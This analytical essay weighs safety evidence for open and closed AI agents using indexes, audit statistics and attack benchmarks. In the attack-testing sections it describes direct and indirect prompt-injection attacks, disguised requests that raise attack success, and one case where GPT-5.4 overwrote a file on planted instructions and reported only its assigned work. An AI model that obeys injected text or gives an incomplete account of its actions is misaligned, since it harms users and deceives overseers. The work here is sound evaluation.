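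The number of agents with meaningful third-party testing could be anywhere from three to seven. If 23 agents have no information on such testing, seven should have some, but the paper names only three with documented tests: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. Some of the remaining entries may mention a test without a usable result, as HubSpot's does, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Four system cards or two

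Staufer and colleagues also give two different counts of system cards. In their findings, they list four products with agent-specific cards: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In a case study, they write that only two systems have a dedicated card: ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

The number of products with a dedicated card seems to depend on what counts as one. The AI Agent Index's *Codex* entry cites an addendum to a system card, and its *Claude Code* entry cites the card for the model Claude Opus 4.5, which has a section on agentic misuse. Only the other two products have a dedicated card if that means a separate document about the agent, but all four do if a section or an addendum is enough. The Index's *Further Details* page supports the broader reading, since it describes the same four as disclosing "any agentic safety evaluations", which requires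 less than publishing a separate card.

Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is not one of the 30 indexed agents. It appears in the AI Agent Index's *Gemini CLI* entry only as an example of an underlying model that Google tested in agentic settings. Of the 30 agents, three have a card on the broad reading, and only the discontinued ChatGPT Agent has one on the strict reading.

### The most complete entry

Claude Code, a closed-source agent, was the only one of the 30 agents for which Staufer and colleagues found information in all eight safety fields. Someone who relied on documentation alone would have learned more about the safety of Claude Code than about that of Browser Use, which is open-source.

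The AI Agent Index entry for Claude Code gives limited evidence about the agent itself. Four of the eight fields (the risks evaluated, internal evaluations, third-party testing and benchmarks) cite the Opus 4.5 system card. Under the Index team's instructions, tests of a model alone don't count as tests of the agent unless the developer puts them in context. The card arguably meets this condition, because it covers agentic misuse and reports a test by the security company Gray Swan of how well the model resists attacks when it uses tools. But according to the entry, users can run Claude Code with any Claude model, and the default depends on their subscription, so results for Opus 4.5 don't cover a customer who runs a different model. The harness can also change safety results, so the Opus 4.5 results may not fully cover Claude Code even when it runs on that model.

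Claude Code's field for known incidents counts as filled because attackers used the agent in a cyber-espionage campaign. An agent with no known incidents gets "None found", so it cannot score eight out of eight. Without that field, Claude Code has seven out of seven, and Codex and Gemini CLI, which both had open harnesses, have six each.

A filled field can also contain a statement that later proves too strong. According to the documentation the Index cites, Claude Code can write only within the folder where the user started it, including its subfolders. The symbolic-link flaw that Anthropic fixed in release 2.1.251 shows that the program didn't always enforce this rule.

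### Open and closed agents side by side

The next table compares Claude Code with four of the seven agents that have open harnesses. "Yes" means only that the entry contains some information, not that the safeguard works or that the results were good.

| Safety field | Codex | Gemini CLI | Browser Use | MobileAgent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Yes | Yes | None found | None found | Yes |
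| Sandboxing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risks evaluated | Yes | For the models | None found | None found | For the model |
| Internal safety evaluations | Yes | For the models | None found | None found | For the model |
| Third-party testing | Yes | None found | None found | None found | For the model |
| Benchmarks | Yes | For the models | None found | Yes | For the model |
| Bug bounty or reporting channel | None found | Yes | Yes | None found | Yes |
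| Known incidents | None found | None found | None found | None found | Yes |
| Fields filled | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The split among the open agents follows how involved their developers are in safety testing. OpenAI and Google already test and document their models, and their agents have six filled fields each. Browser Use is a smaller company that builds on other companies' models. But large developers don't always document safety well. The AI Agent Index's entry for *mobile agent*, Alibaba's agent for operating phones, lists results on seven graphical-interface benchmarks and nothing on safety evaluations.

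Staufer and colleagues don't break their totals down by openness, but the totals narrow the range of possible results. The other three open agents are ByteDance's Agent TARS, n8n's agents and WRITER's agent. Claude Code was the only agent with eight filled safety fields, and the two agents tied for last had one each, so each of these three has between two and seven, or between 6 and 21 together. The whole Index has 105 filled safety fields, so subtracting the total for all the open agents gives the total for the closed ones.

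| Group | Filled safety fields | Share filled |
|---|---|---|
| The four open agents in the previous table | 16 of 32 | 50% |
| All seven open agents | 22 to 37 of 56 | 39% to 66% |
| All 23 closed agents | 68 to 83 of 184 | 37% to 45% |

The ranges for the seven open and 23 closed agents overlap, so either group could be better documented on average. The open agents have the higher average if the remaining three have at least nine filled fields in total.

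Even an exact count would be weak evidence, because the Index includes only seven open agents. If one of them had seven filled fields instead of two, the group's share would rise by nine percentage points. The seven are also not a random sample of open projects, because the selection rules favour popular products and well-funded companies. The team considered Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent, for example, but included none of them in the final 30. The Index therefore provides little information about projects that volunteers or research groups maintain.

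A closed agent can have more safety documentation than open ones, as Claude Code does, and an open harness can come with extensive documentation, as Codex does. The sample is large enough to refute a claim about all open or all closed agents, but not to show how much documentation a typical open agent has.

### Grading what developers claim

Counting how many documentation fields are filled in gives a promise the same weight as a test result. An evaluator can learn more by grading each claim on how an outsider could check it, and four grades are enough for most documents.

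The lowest grade is a stated policy, such as a promise to monitor for misuse. Outsiders can hold the developer to it later but can rarely see whether the developer is keeping it. A described mechanism is more specific. For instance, Google's documentation for Gemini CLI describes a restricted "safe mode" that switches off certain features when the user hasn't marked a folder as trusted. A user can open an untrusted folder and see whether those features stop working. If the harness is open, a reader can also look for the restriction in the code, so a documented mechanism is easier to check in an open agent than in a closed one.

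A reported result gives the outcome of a test but not enough detail to repeat it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) criticises an example from Meta, which stated that it had not detected "meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" from its model Llama 3.1 405B. Readers couldn't tell what Meta had tested or how large an effect it would have considered meaningful. The highest grade is a result published with its method and data: the tasks, the exact version and settings, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and the outcomes. Another team can then repeat the test or at least find mistakes in the analysis.

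A reported result also needs to include whether the model's safeguards were on. Bowen and colleagues found that companies often reported tests from before or after adding safeguards, but not both. Tests without safeguards show what someone could do with the model after bypassing them, and tests with safeguards show how hard they are to bypass.

The paper demonstrated the idea on four models that are now old. The researchers first measured knowledge of dangerous chemistry with questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, because they had no access to versions without safeguards. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with less than 15%. Either test alone would have missed part of the difference in risk. The researchers chose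 their risk thresholds arbitrarily and don't present the exercise as a formal safety evaluation.

For a fully open agent, the test result without safeguards matters more, because anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the refusals away. Outsiders normally use a closed agent with its safeguards on, so the result with safeguards is closer to what they will experience. An evaluator who compares only refusal rates would miss this difference.

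The table shows the grades for Codex's documentation, including its system card addendum, and for Browser Use's security documentation, both as of the end of 2025.

| Product and claim | Grade | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Codex: OpenAI is expanding its monitoring and enforcement against misuse | Stated policy | Very little, since this happens inside OpenAI |
| Codex: a sandbox suited to the operating system is on by default | Described mechanism | The public code and the behaviour of an installed copy |
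| Codex: an outside evaluator, Irregular, tested attack skills | Reported result | Who tested it and in which areas; a repeat would require the tasks and settings |
| Browser Use: people can report vulnerabilities through GitHub | Stated policy | Whether the channel exists and which advisories the company publishes |
| Browser Use: developers should run it in a sandbox, but don't have to | Described mechanism | The public code and the behaviour of an installed copy |

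Codex has the stronger documentation. According to the AI Agent Index, OpenAI evaluated it for risks from cyberattacks, data destruction, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Irregular tested it on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, simulated network attacks, and evasion. These tests measure what someone could do to other people's systems with the agent's help, not whether Codex asks before it deletes a user's files. The data destruction evaluation is closer to that question, but an agent could avoid destructive actions without ever asking for approval.

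The claim about Codex's sandbox is probably the best supported of the five, even though a described mechanism ranks below a reported result. Readers can confirm it in the source code, as Barbaste and colleagues did. The addendum may no longer describe the current product well, because the Codex harness has grown so fast.

Browser Use makes fewer claims, and outsiders can check much of what it does claim, but it published no safety results. Its marketing, as quoted in its AI Agent Index entry, would also worry website owners, because it calls the company's browser infrastructure "stealth by default" and offers to bypass tests meant to keep bots out. A developer's documentation can therefore lower an evaluator's confidence as well as raise it.

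### What silence implies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores missing information more strictly than the AI Agent Index does. It rates companies that develop large models on 100 indicators and awards a point only when a company has disclosed enough information, whatever the company does in private. In the 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, the average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers changed some indicators and added companies between the two editions, so the averages aren't directly comparable. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

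A transparency index can reasonably score missing information as zero, but that score doesn't measure safety. A company that is open about its models may still disclose little about its agents. IBM's agent platform, watsonx Orchestrate, is one of four products for which Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop an agent that runs by itself.

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied when buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news. They considered a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it to buyers at no cost, and who may stay silent but can't lie. Suppose that safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that buyers at first assume a silent vendor's agent has the average score, 50. Every vendor with a score above 50 then gains by publishing it. The remaining silent vendors now average 25, so those above 25 have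 a reason to publish too. This continues until every vendor except the one with the worst score has a reason to publish. Buyers should therefore assume the worst of any vendor that stays silent.

The market for agents does not fit this model. The developers of 25 of the 30 indexed agents published no internal safety results. Several of the model's assumptions fail, because testing and publication cost money, buyers can't easily verify what a vendor publishes, and many buyers may never ask for results. Some developers also have no results to publish.

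Ronald Dye analysed that last possibility in 1985. In his model, buyers can't distinguish a firm that has no information from one that is hiding it. Let *p* be the probability that a vendor has no test results. A vendor with results publishes them if its score is above some threshold *t* and otherwise stays silent. A vendor exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so *t* must equal the average score that buyers expect from a silent vendor. That group contains untested agents, which average 50, and tested agents with scores below *t*, which average *t*/2. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, this gives

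*t* = [50*p* + (1 − *p*)(*t*/100)(*t*/2)] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(*t*/100)],

which simplifies to *t* = 100√*p* / (1 + √*p*).

If every vendor has test results, buyers should expect a silent vendor's agent to score 0, as in the earlier theory. If there is a 1% chance that the vendor has no results, they should expect about 9, and if the chance is 81%, about 47, which is only slightly below average. Evaluators should therefore treat silence as a worse sign when the vendor is more likely to have run tests.

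Perplexity seems fairly likely to have relevant results, because it has published research on protecting browser agents from prompt injection and so has people who know how to test for it. It is therefore a bad sign that Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet. Perplexity may have tested Comet and disliked the results, or it may have released the product without such a test. It could also have kept good results private to avoid helping attackers or competitors, so the lack of a published evaluation doesn't prove that Comet is unsafe.

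A volunteer project such as Aider may have no money or staff for formal safety tests. An evaluator can infer little from its lack of published safety results, because it would probably have published none whether the agent was safe or not. This isn't reassuring, because the figure of 47 is close to 50 only under the example's assumption that untested agents are average, and an evaluator may have good reasons to expect less of an agent with no sandbox. Volunteers can still disclose some facts with little effort. Pi's developers, for example, state plainly that their agent has no built-in sandbox. That counts as "None", which is more useful to a buyer than "None found".

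Dye treats the lack of information as a matter of chance, but companies decide whether to test. A vendor that expects bad results might avoid testing so that it has no results to withhold. Evaluators can make this harder by asking the vendor whether it has tested the agent, even if it won't release the results. An honest "no" establishes that the evidence doesn't exist, while a "yes" followed by a refusal to share the results is closer to the case that Grossman and Milgrom described.

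Staufer and colleagues came close to asking this when they sent companies the draft entries and explained what "None found" meant. An empty safety field is stronger evidence if the company saw it and left it empty than if nobody contacted the company. Still, the four-week response period ran over Christmas and New Year, and an e-mail from academics may never have reached anyone who knew the answer. A customer negotiating a large contract would be harder to ignore. An evaluator without that leverage can run the agent and produce some of the missing results.

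## What testing from outside shows

Anyone with an account or an installed copy can give an agent tasks and record what it does. An outsider can run these black-box tests the same way on open and closed agents, but can read the source code only of open ones. Researchers disagree about how much these tests can establish, and the answer depends on the claim an evaluator wants to support.

### The dispute over black-box access

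*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives five reasons why auditors need more than a system's inputs and outputs. The most basic is that an AI system accepts more possible inputs than anyone could try. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they may miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which an ordinary test set probably won't include.

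Black-box access also prevents auditors from studying the parts of a system separately. When a hosted agent refuses a dangerous task, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter that screens requests before they reach it. The difference matters if the vendor later removes the filter or someone uses the same model in a product without one.

Results from outside testing can mislead because they depend on the inputs the auditors chose. A developer who knows the test can change how the system responds to the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

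Explanations based on black-box access are often unreliable. Auditors can vary an input and see how the output changes, but this may not identify what caused a decision. Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't help much, since the explanations language models generate tend not to match the process that produced the answer.

Finally, black-box tests give developers little help in fixing flaws. Developers can train the model on the examples it failed, but the flaw may persist for other inputs. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers almost entirely undid a model's safety training by training it further on a few harmful examples.

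*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls black-box access the necessary minimum for an audit because it lets auditors test how the finished model behaves. The training data, a description of the training procedure or the model's structure can't establish this, since models that share any one of these can behave very differently. Cen and Alur compare testing the finished model to crash-testing a car.

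They also see practical advantages in black-box tests, which don't expose trade secrets and let auditors try situations that haven't yet come up in real use. The same test works on systems with different designs, and still works after a developer changes the design. Auditors can also repeat it cheaply.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues accept that querying a system is useful, and Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not always sufficient. For instance, it can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. The two papers' arguments apply to different claims, as the example of an agent that deletes files shows.

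| Claim | What a black-box test can establish |
|---|---|
| The agent always asks before deleting a file | One deletion without a question refutes it, but no number of successes proves it |
| It deletes without asking in fewer than 1% of tasks like these | Enough runs can support this for the system as tested |
| It asks because the harness forces it to | Very little, since an instruction in the prompt could produce the same behaviour |
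| It resists every attack | One successful attack refutes it, while a failed attack shows only that this attack failed |

Casper and colleagues' argument is strongest for claims that a failure never happens and claims about causes. They note that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Cen and Alur's argument is strongest for claims about how often something happens in actual use, which evaluators often can't determine from source code.

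Cen and Alur's claim that black-box results "are guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice" holds only if the auditor tests the same system that users get and the developer hasn't tuned it to the test. For a closed agent, outsiders have to take both conditions on trust.

### How many runs a claim needs

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, which makes its assumptions explicit. If an agent completes 300 tasks without a harmful act, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harmful acts is about 1%. An agent that caused harm in 1% of such tasks would have only about a 5% chance of completing all 300 without causing harm. One harmful act in the 300 tasks would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

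In Cen and Alur's scheme, the starting hypothesis works like a legal presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it has to supply the evidence. If a regulator presumes the agent causes harm in at least 1% of tasks, 300 clean runs are just enough to reject the presumption at the usual 5% level. If the regulator presumes the agent is safe, that presumption holds after ten clean runs, or with no runs at all. The choice of presumption can therefore matter more than the data, so a standard for open and closed agents would have to use the same one for both.

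Comparing two agents usually takes more runs than testing one. Suppose one agent causes harm in 12 of 200 runs (6%) and another in 6 of 200 (3%). The standard error of the difference is

√(0.06 × 0.94/200 + 0.03 × 0.97/200) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 3-point difference, so it runs from about −1 to 7 points. The evaluator can't conclude that the second agent is safer, although it caused harm half as often in the test. If the true rates were 6% and 3%, the evaluator would need about 750 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

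These calculations assume that the runs are independent. They probably aren't if the 200 runs consist of 20 tasks repeated ten times each, because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the 200 runs contain about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly −6.5 to 12.5 points. Adding new tasks narrows the interval more than repeating old ones. Evaluators can also do so by giving both agents the same tasks and comparing the results task by task.

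### Separating the model from the harness

A closed agent that causes less harm than an open one may have a safer model, a safer harness or both. Evaluators can separate the effects of the model and the harness by holding one fixed and varying the other. The examples in the table use OpenClaw, the OpenAI Agents SDK (OpenAI's kit for building agents) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model.

| What varies | Example | What the comparison can show |
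|---|---|---|
| The model | OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, then with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | The effect of the model in that harness |
| The harness | GPT-5.2 in OpenClaw, then in the OpenAI Agents SDK | The effect of the harness on that model |
| Both | Claude Code with a Claude model against OpenClaw with a GPT model | Which product did better, but not why |

A buyer choosing between two finished products may need only the comparison in the last row, but someone who wants to know whether open weights or open code make agents less safe needs the other two.

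The harness can greatly affect a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that requires a model to work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, reports two scores for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

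The harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. The technology news site TNW reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also admits that it, like many others, had wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

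ARC-AGI-3 measures capability, so these scores don't show how much a harness changes safety. A harness that preserves earlier reasoning might help an agent remember a user's restrictions, but it might also help the agent finish a harmful task.

The ARC results also led to a dispute about what counts as a fair comparison. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and compression of long conversations, and argues that the official set-up had held the model back. François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general settings available to every customer are acceptable, but harnesses built for the benchmark are not. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he conceded that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity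 issue", but he considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

Safety testers face the same choice between putting every model in an identical harness and testing each agent as its vendor ships it. An identical harness isolates the model but may produce agents that nobody uses. Testing the shipped agent is closer to what users experience but mixes the effects of the model and the harness. Chollet's condition makes sense for both approaches, because a reader who knows the settings can at least tell which comparison the testers made.

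Evaluators can sometimes vary the model even when the harness is closed. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) used Claude Code to write mathematical proofs, which a separate program checked. They ran it on the same 40 statements with Claude Opus 4.7 and with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. They rented Kimi from a hosting service that accepts requests in Anthropic's format, so Claude Code could send its requests there.

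Both models eventually proved all 40 statements. Opus succeeded at the first attempt on 72.5% of them and Kimi on 55%, and Kimi took about seven times as long overall. With only 40 statements, the 95% interval for the gap in first-attempt success runs from about −3 to 38 points. The difference was clearer elsewhere in the project, where the open model often failed at proofs longer than about 50 lines, even after 30 retries.

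The study measured capability, but a safety tester could make the same swap. To interpret the result, the tester would have to find out whether the swap also replaced the model that Claude Code uses to classify risky actions. Requests sent to another company would also bypass any safeguards on Anthropic's servers. The swap is possible because Claude Code runs on the user's machine and can send its requests to a different service. Users of a fully hosted agent normally cannot do this.

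### Attacks on open-weight and closed models

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, varied both models and harnesses in a large safety test. They simulated more than 50 services and computer environments, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, so that agents' harmful actions would not affect real people. The test included 1,878 direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, and 1,998 indirect attacks, in which someone else plants malicious instructions in material the agent reads. It also included 2,806 ordinary tasks to measure whether the agents were useful.

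After each run, a program checked the simulated environment, for example to see whether money had moved. It counted an attack as successful only if the attacker's goal was fully achieved. Checking the environment is better than reading the agent's replies, since some agents carried out a harmful action and then refused.

| Harness | Model | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
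|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 51.0% | 40.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 46.7% | 80.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B (open weights) | 46.5% | 28.5% | 36.2% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 28.9% | 17.7% | 86.3% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 38.6% | 35.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open weights) | 59.6% | 41.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.9% | 25.2% | 80.8% |
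| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 47.9% | 55.7% | 87.0% |

Open-weight models were not always easier to attack in these tests. GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, had lower attack success rates than either closed GPT model in the same harness, partly because it often failed to carry out instructions, whether ordinary or malicious. On tasks involving customer records, it completed only 4.2% of the ordinary work, and 9.3% of indirect attacks on it succeeded, compared with 72.7% and 66.4% for GPT-5.2.

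Dividing the attack success rate by the completion rate wouldn't correct for this. GPT-OSS-120B carried out 46.5% of the direct attacks but only 36.2% of the ordinary tasks, so the harmful tasks were probably easier for it. An evaluator would have to sort the failed attacks into refusals and botched attempts.

Chen and colleagues' tables contradict their conclusion that GPT-OSS-120B is substantially less safe than all the closed models, including GPT-5.2 in the same harness. On tasks that involve a computer's files, direct attacks on GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 70.0% of the time and indirect attacks 32.8%. The rates were higher for GPT-5.2 (83.6% and 44.3%) and GPT-5.4 (84.0% and 37.5%). Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 had much lower rates than all three, at 22.6% and 17.6%.

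DeepSeek-V4-Pro provides better evidence of a weakness in an open-weight model. In OpenClaw, direct attacks on it succeeded about twice as often as on GPT-5.5. Against indirect attacks, it was much weaker than GPT-5.5 but only about 6 points weaker than GPT-5.2. It completed about as many ordinary tasks as both GPT models, so incompetence can't explain the difference. However, one open-weight model tested in one harness can't represent all open-weight models.

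Changing the harness also affected how often attacks succeeded. With GPT-5.2 as the model, moving from the OpenAI Agents SDK to OpenClaw cut the success rate from 58.8% to 38.6% for direct attacks and from 46.7% to 35.6% for indirect attacks. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by only two points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the harness plays the dominant role for most of the agents they tested. Their figures don't clearly support this, because changing the model within OpenClaw shifted the success rate by up to 31 points for direct attacks and up to 24 for indirect attacks.

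The way they developed the attacks may also exaggerate the effect of the harness. They refined each attack until it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in the OpenAI Agents SDK, then used it on every agent. OpenClaw and the Claude models may therefore have done better partly because nobody had adapted the attacks to them. An attacker who adapted them to Claude Code or OpenClaw might succeed more often than the table suggests.

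Some of the detailed results compare a closed harness, Claude Code, with an open one, OpenClaw, while keeping the model fixed. On file tasks, direct attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 26.2% of the time in Claude Code and 24.2% in OpenClaw. On macOS tasks, the rates were 26.2% and 14.2%. The macOS percentages are consistent with only 50 direct attacks in each harness, of which 13 succeeded in Claude Code and 7 in OpenClaw. If the two sets of runs are treated as independent, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3.5 to 27.5 percentage points. These results are therefore not good evidence that either harness protects the model better than the other.

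In one test, GPT-5.4 altered a file without permission. The user asked for documentation from a software project, while malicious text in a tool's description told the agent to overwrite a source file. GPT-5.4 did both but reported only the documentation. The attack succeeded against five of eight combinations of model and harness. Those that resisted it included GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Opus 4.6 in both of its harnesses.

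### Why a text benchmark gives a different answer

*DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference between open and closed models on text safety. Across 14 language models tested on a collection of safety benchmarks, the closed models averaged 0.7262 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the open ones averaged 0.7162. The gap was larger on benchmarks that combine images and text, where closed models averaged 0.6000 and open ones 0.5450.

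This finding and the results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro need not conflict, because the two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues tested models without tools and judged their written answers. Some of their benchmarks test for factual errors, including medical ones. A model can score well on such tests and still be persuaded to send private data to a stranger once it has access to an e-mail account.

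Chen and colleagues also found that agents resisted requests for prohibited content better than they resisted attacks that depend on context. Sending a file can be harmless in one situation and a data leak in another, so the agent has to work out who wants the file and why, a skill that tests of written answers barely measure.

Results also depend on how strong the attacks are. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents openly malicious instructions for the file tasks, every agent refused every time. After they disguised the requests, the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 0% to 84%. An evaluator who used only the undisguised requests would have found no difference between open and closed models and might have concluded that all of them were safe. Likewise, the 1% limit from 300 clean runs applies only to tasks like those in the test.

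The studies also used different models. Zhang and colleagues tested neither DeepSeek-V4-Pro nor GPT-OSS-120B, and their scores varied widely within both the open and closed groups. On text, the best and worst models were 0.17 apart, while the averages for open and closed models were 0.01 apart. Qwen3, an open model, was in the top tier with Claude, and Google's closed Gemini Flash was in the bottom tier with the open Kimi.

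The two sets of results are therefore compatible. In text-only tests, a buyer can infer almost nothing about a model's score from whether it is open. When models ran as agents under attack, one capable open-weight model was easier to misuse than two closed models in the same harness. Neither result establishes how open and closed agents compare in general.

### When the closed system changes

Black-box results for a closed agent apply to the system as it was during the test, and the vendor can change that system with or without notice. OpenAI announced the new model for ChatGPT Work. OpenCode users noticed Anthropic's login check at once because their program stopped working, but they might never notice a slightly weaker safety filter.

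A vendor might also use more than one model, routing simple requests to a cheaper one or falling back on another when the usual model is overloaded. These may be legitimate ways to run a service, but an evaluator who doesn't know about them may attribute one model's behaviour to another.

In *model substitution*, a provider secretly answers with a different model from the one the customer pays for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses how a provider could avoid detection by mixing the two models' outputs at random, using the advertised model only for questions it recognises as tests, or substituting a compressed version of the advertised model. Any of these would undermine Cen and Alur's argument that black-box tests show how a system behaves in practice.

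The problem is worse for agents because they call a model many times during a task. Suppose a provider sends a random 10% of calls to a substitute model. An agent that makes 20 calls per task would then use the substitute at least once in about 88% of runs (1 − 0.9²⁰).

Researchers are developing ways to detect a substituted model from text alone. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a method that measures how surprising each response would be if it came from the advertised model. Ordinary differences in settings, such as how much randomness the provider allows in word choice, shift a whole batch of responses together, while a substitute produces individual responses that remain unusual across those settings. The evaluation used 143,955 responses, including some from 26 honest services that offered the open-weight models Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it.

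Detection is difficult even under these conditions. No single response reveals a substitution, so an auditor needs many. *API-TAIL* reports that some methods that had to tolerate the same range of legitimate settings had no power to detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests.

To measure how surprising a response would be from the advertised model, an auditor needs the probabilities that model assigns to it. Anyone can compute these for an open-weight model by running a copy, but the vendor of a closed model has to share them. The method is therefore much more useful to people who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company than to people who test GPT or Claude.

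Providers of closed models may also hide the model's reasoning, by returning a summary or by passing it back in a form that outsiders can't read, as in ARC Prize's adapter run of GPT-6 Astra. Without the full reasoning, a tester may be unable to tell whether an agent that didn't carry out an attack recognised the danger or misunderstood the task. With an open-weight model, the tester can record all of the reasoning text, though Casper and colleagues' warning about unreliable explanations applies to that too.

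The vendor's terms of use can also limit the test. If the terms forbid some kinds of attack, or the vendor closes the tester's account partway through, the published results may leave out the most important attacks. A tester who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware doesn't depend on the vendor for continued access, though a licence may still restrict use.

As precautions, evaluators can run the trials of both agents in random order, as Hagar's software does, and repeat a fixed set of tasks throughout the test to look for changes. These checks catch large changes better than small ones. Detecting a rise in harmful acts from 3% to 6% would take hundreds of runs before and after the change, just as it does when comparing two agents.

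An undetected update also weakens the result of a clean test. If the vendor changes the agent halfway through 300 clean runs, only 150 of them apply to the current version, and the upper limit on its rate of harmful acts is about 2% instead of 1%. If the vendor changes it the day after the test ends, none of the runs apply to the current version. With a fully open agent, the evaluator can keep the model, harness and settings fixed throughout the test, and someone else can later repeat the test on the same system.

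## What incident and vulnerability records show

Planned tests cover only what the tester thought to try. People who use or attack an agent find other failures, and some of these reach the public record. Developers and researchers announce vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) in security advisories, and many also get an entry in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws. News reports and company statements cover incidents, in which an agent did something harmful or unauthorised. Because only some failures are made public, a buyer can't assume that the agent with fewer records is safer.

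### Why a count of flaws does not measure safety

The number of publicly known flaws in an agent is the product of three quantities:

published flaws = flaws present × share found × share published

In a hypothetical comparison, an open agent has 40 flaws and a closed agent has 60. People have found 80% of the open agent's flaws and published all of them, so its record lists 32. They have found 30% of the closed agent's flaws, or 18, and published half of those, so its record lists 9. A buyer who picked the agent with fewer recorded flaws would get the one with more actual flaws. If the developers have fixed every flaw found, the open agent has 8 left and the closed agent has 42.

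A short record can also belong to a good product. If a closed agent has 20 flaws, and its vendor finds 18 of them (90%) and publishes half of those, its record also lists 9 flaws, but only 2 remain undiscovered. An outsider who sees only the 9 published flaws can't tell the two closed agents apart.

If the outsider assumes only that people have found 20% to 80% of the closed agent's flaws and that the vendor has published at least a quarter of those, the agent could have had from about 11 to 180 flaws. If people have found 50% to 95% of the open agent's flaws and all of those have been published, it could have had about 34 to 64. The counts therefore don't show which agent had more flaws or how serious each flaw was.

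The share of flaws that a code scanner finds depends heavily on its rules. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two scanners on the flaws behind 217 published advisories for OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant. Semgrep detected 21.7% of them with its standard security rules and 66.8% with rules that the researchers had written for agents. The same change raised CodeQL's detection rate on the same flaws from 13.8% to 75.1%.

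These percentages cover only already disclosed flaws, so they don't show what share of all OpenClaw's flaws the new rules would catch. On current code, the rules also raised so many false alarms that people had to sort through the results by hand. Still, anyone can run such a scanner on an open harness. The vendor of a closed harness can run one on its own code, but outsiders won't know whether it did or what it found.

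### The Index's list of incidents

The AI Agent Index (Staufer et al.) lists incidents or reported security concerns for 8 of its 30 agents: Claude Code, Gemini Enterprise, Manus, Microsoft Copilot Studio, ChatGPT, Opera Neon, Perplexity Comet and ServiceNow's agents. All eight are among the 23 closed agents, and the index lists none for the seven agents with an open harness. This is the opposite of what we would expect if public code raised both the share of vulnerabilities found and the share published, since open agents would then have longer records than closed ones.

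Chance could explain this. A random draw of eight of the 30 agents would include none of the seven open ones about 8% of the time. The eight are also well-known products, which get more attention from researchers and reporters.

The list also mixes misuse of products with flaws in the products themselves, so a combined count doesn't measure either. Claude Code is listed because it was misused in the espionage campaign. Comet is listed because security researchers found that web pages could pass it commands and that specially made links could extract data from connected services.

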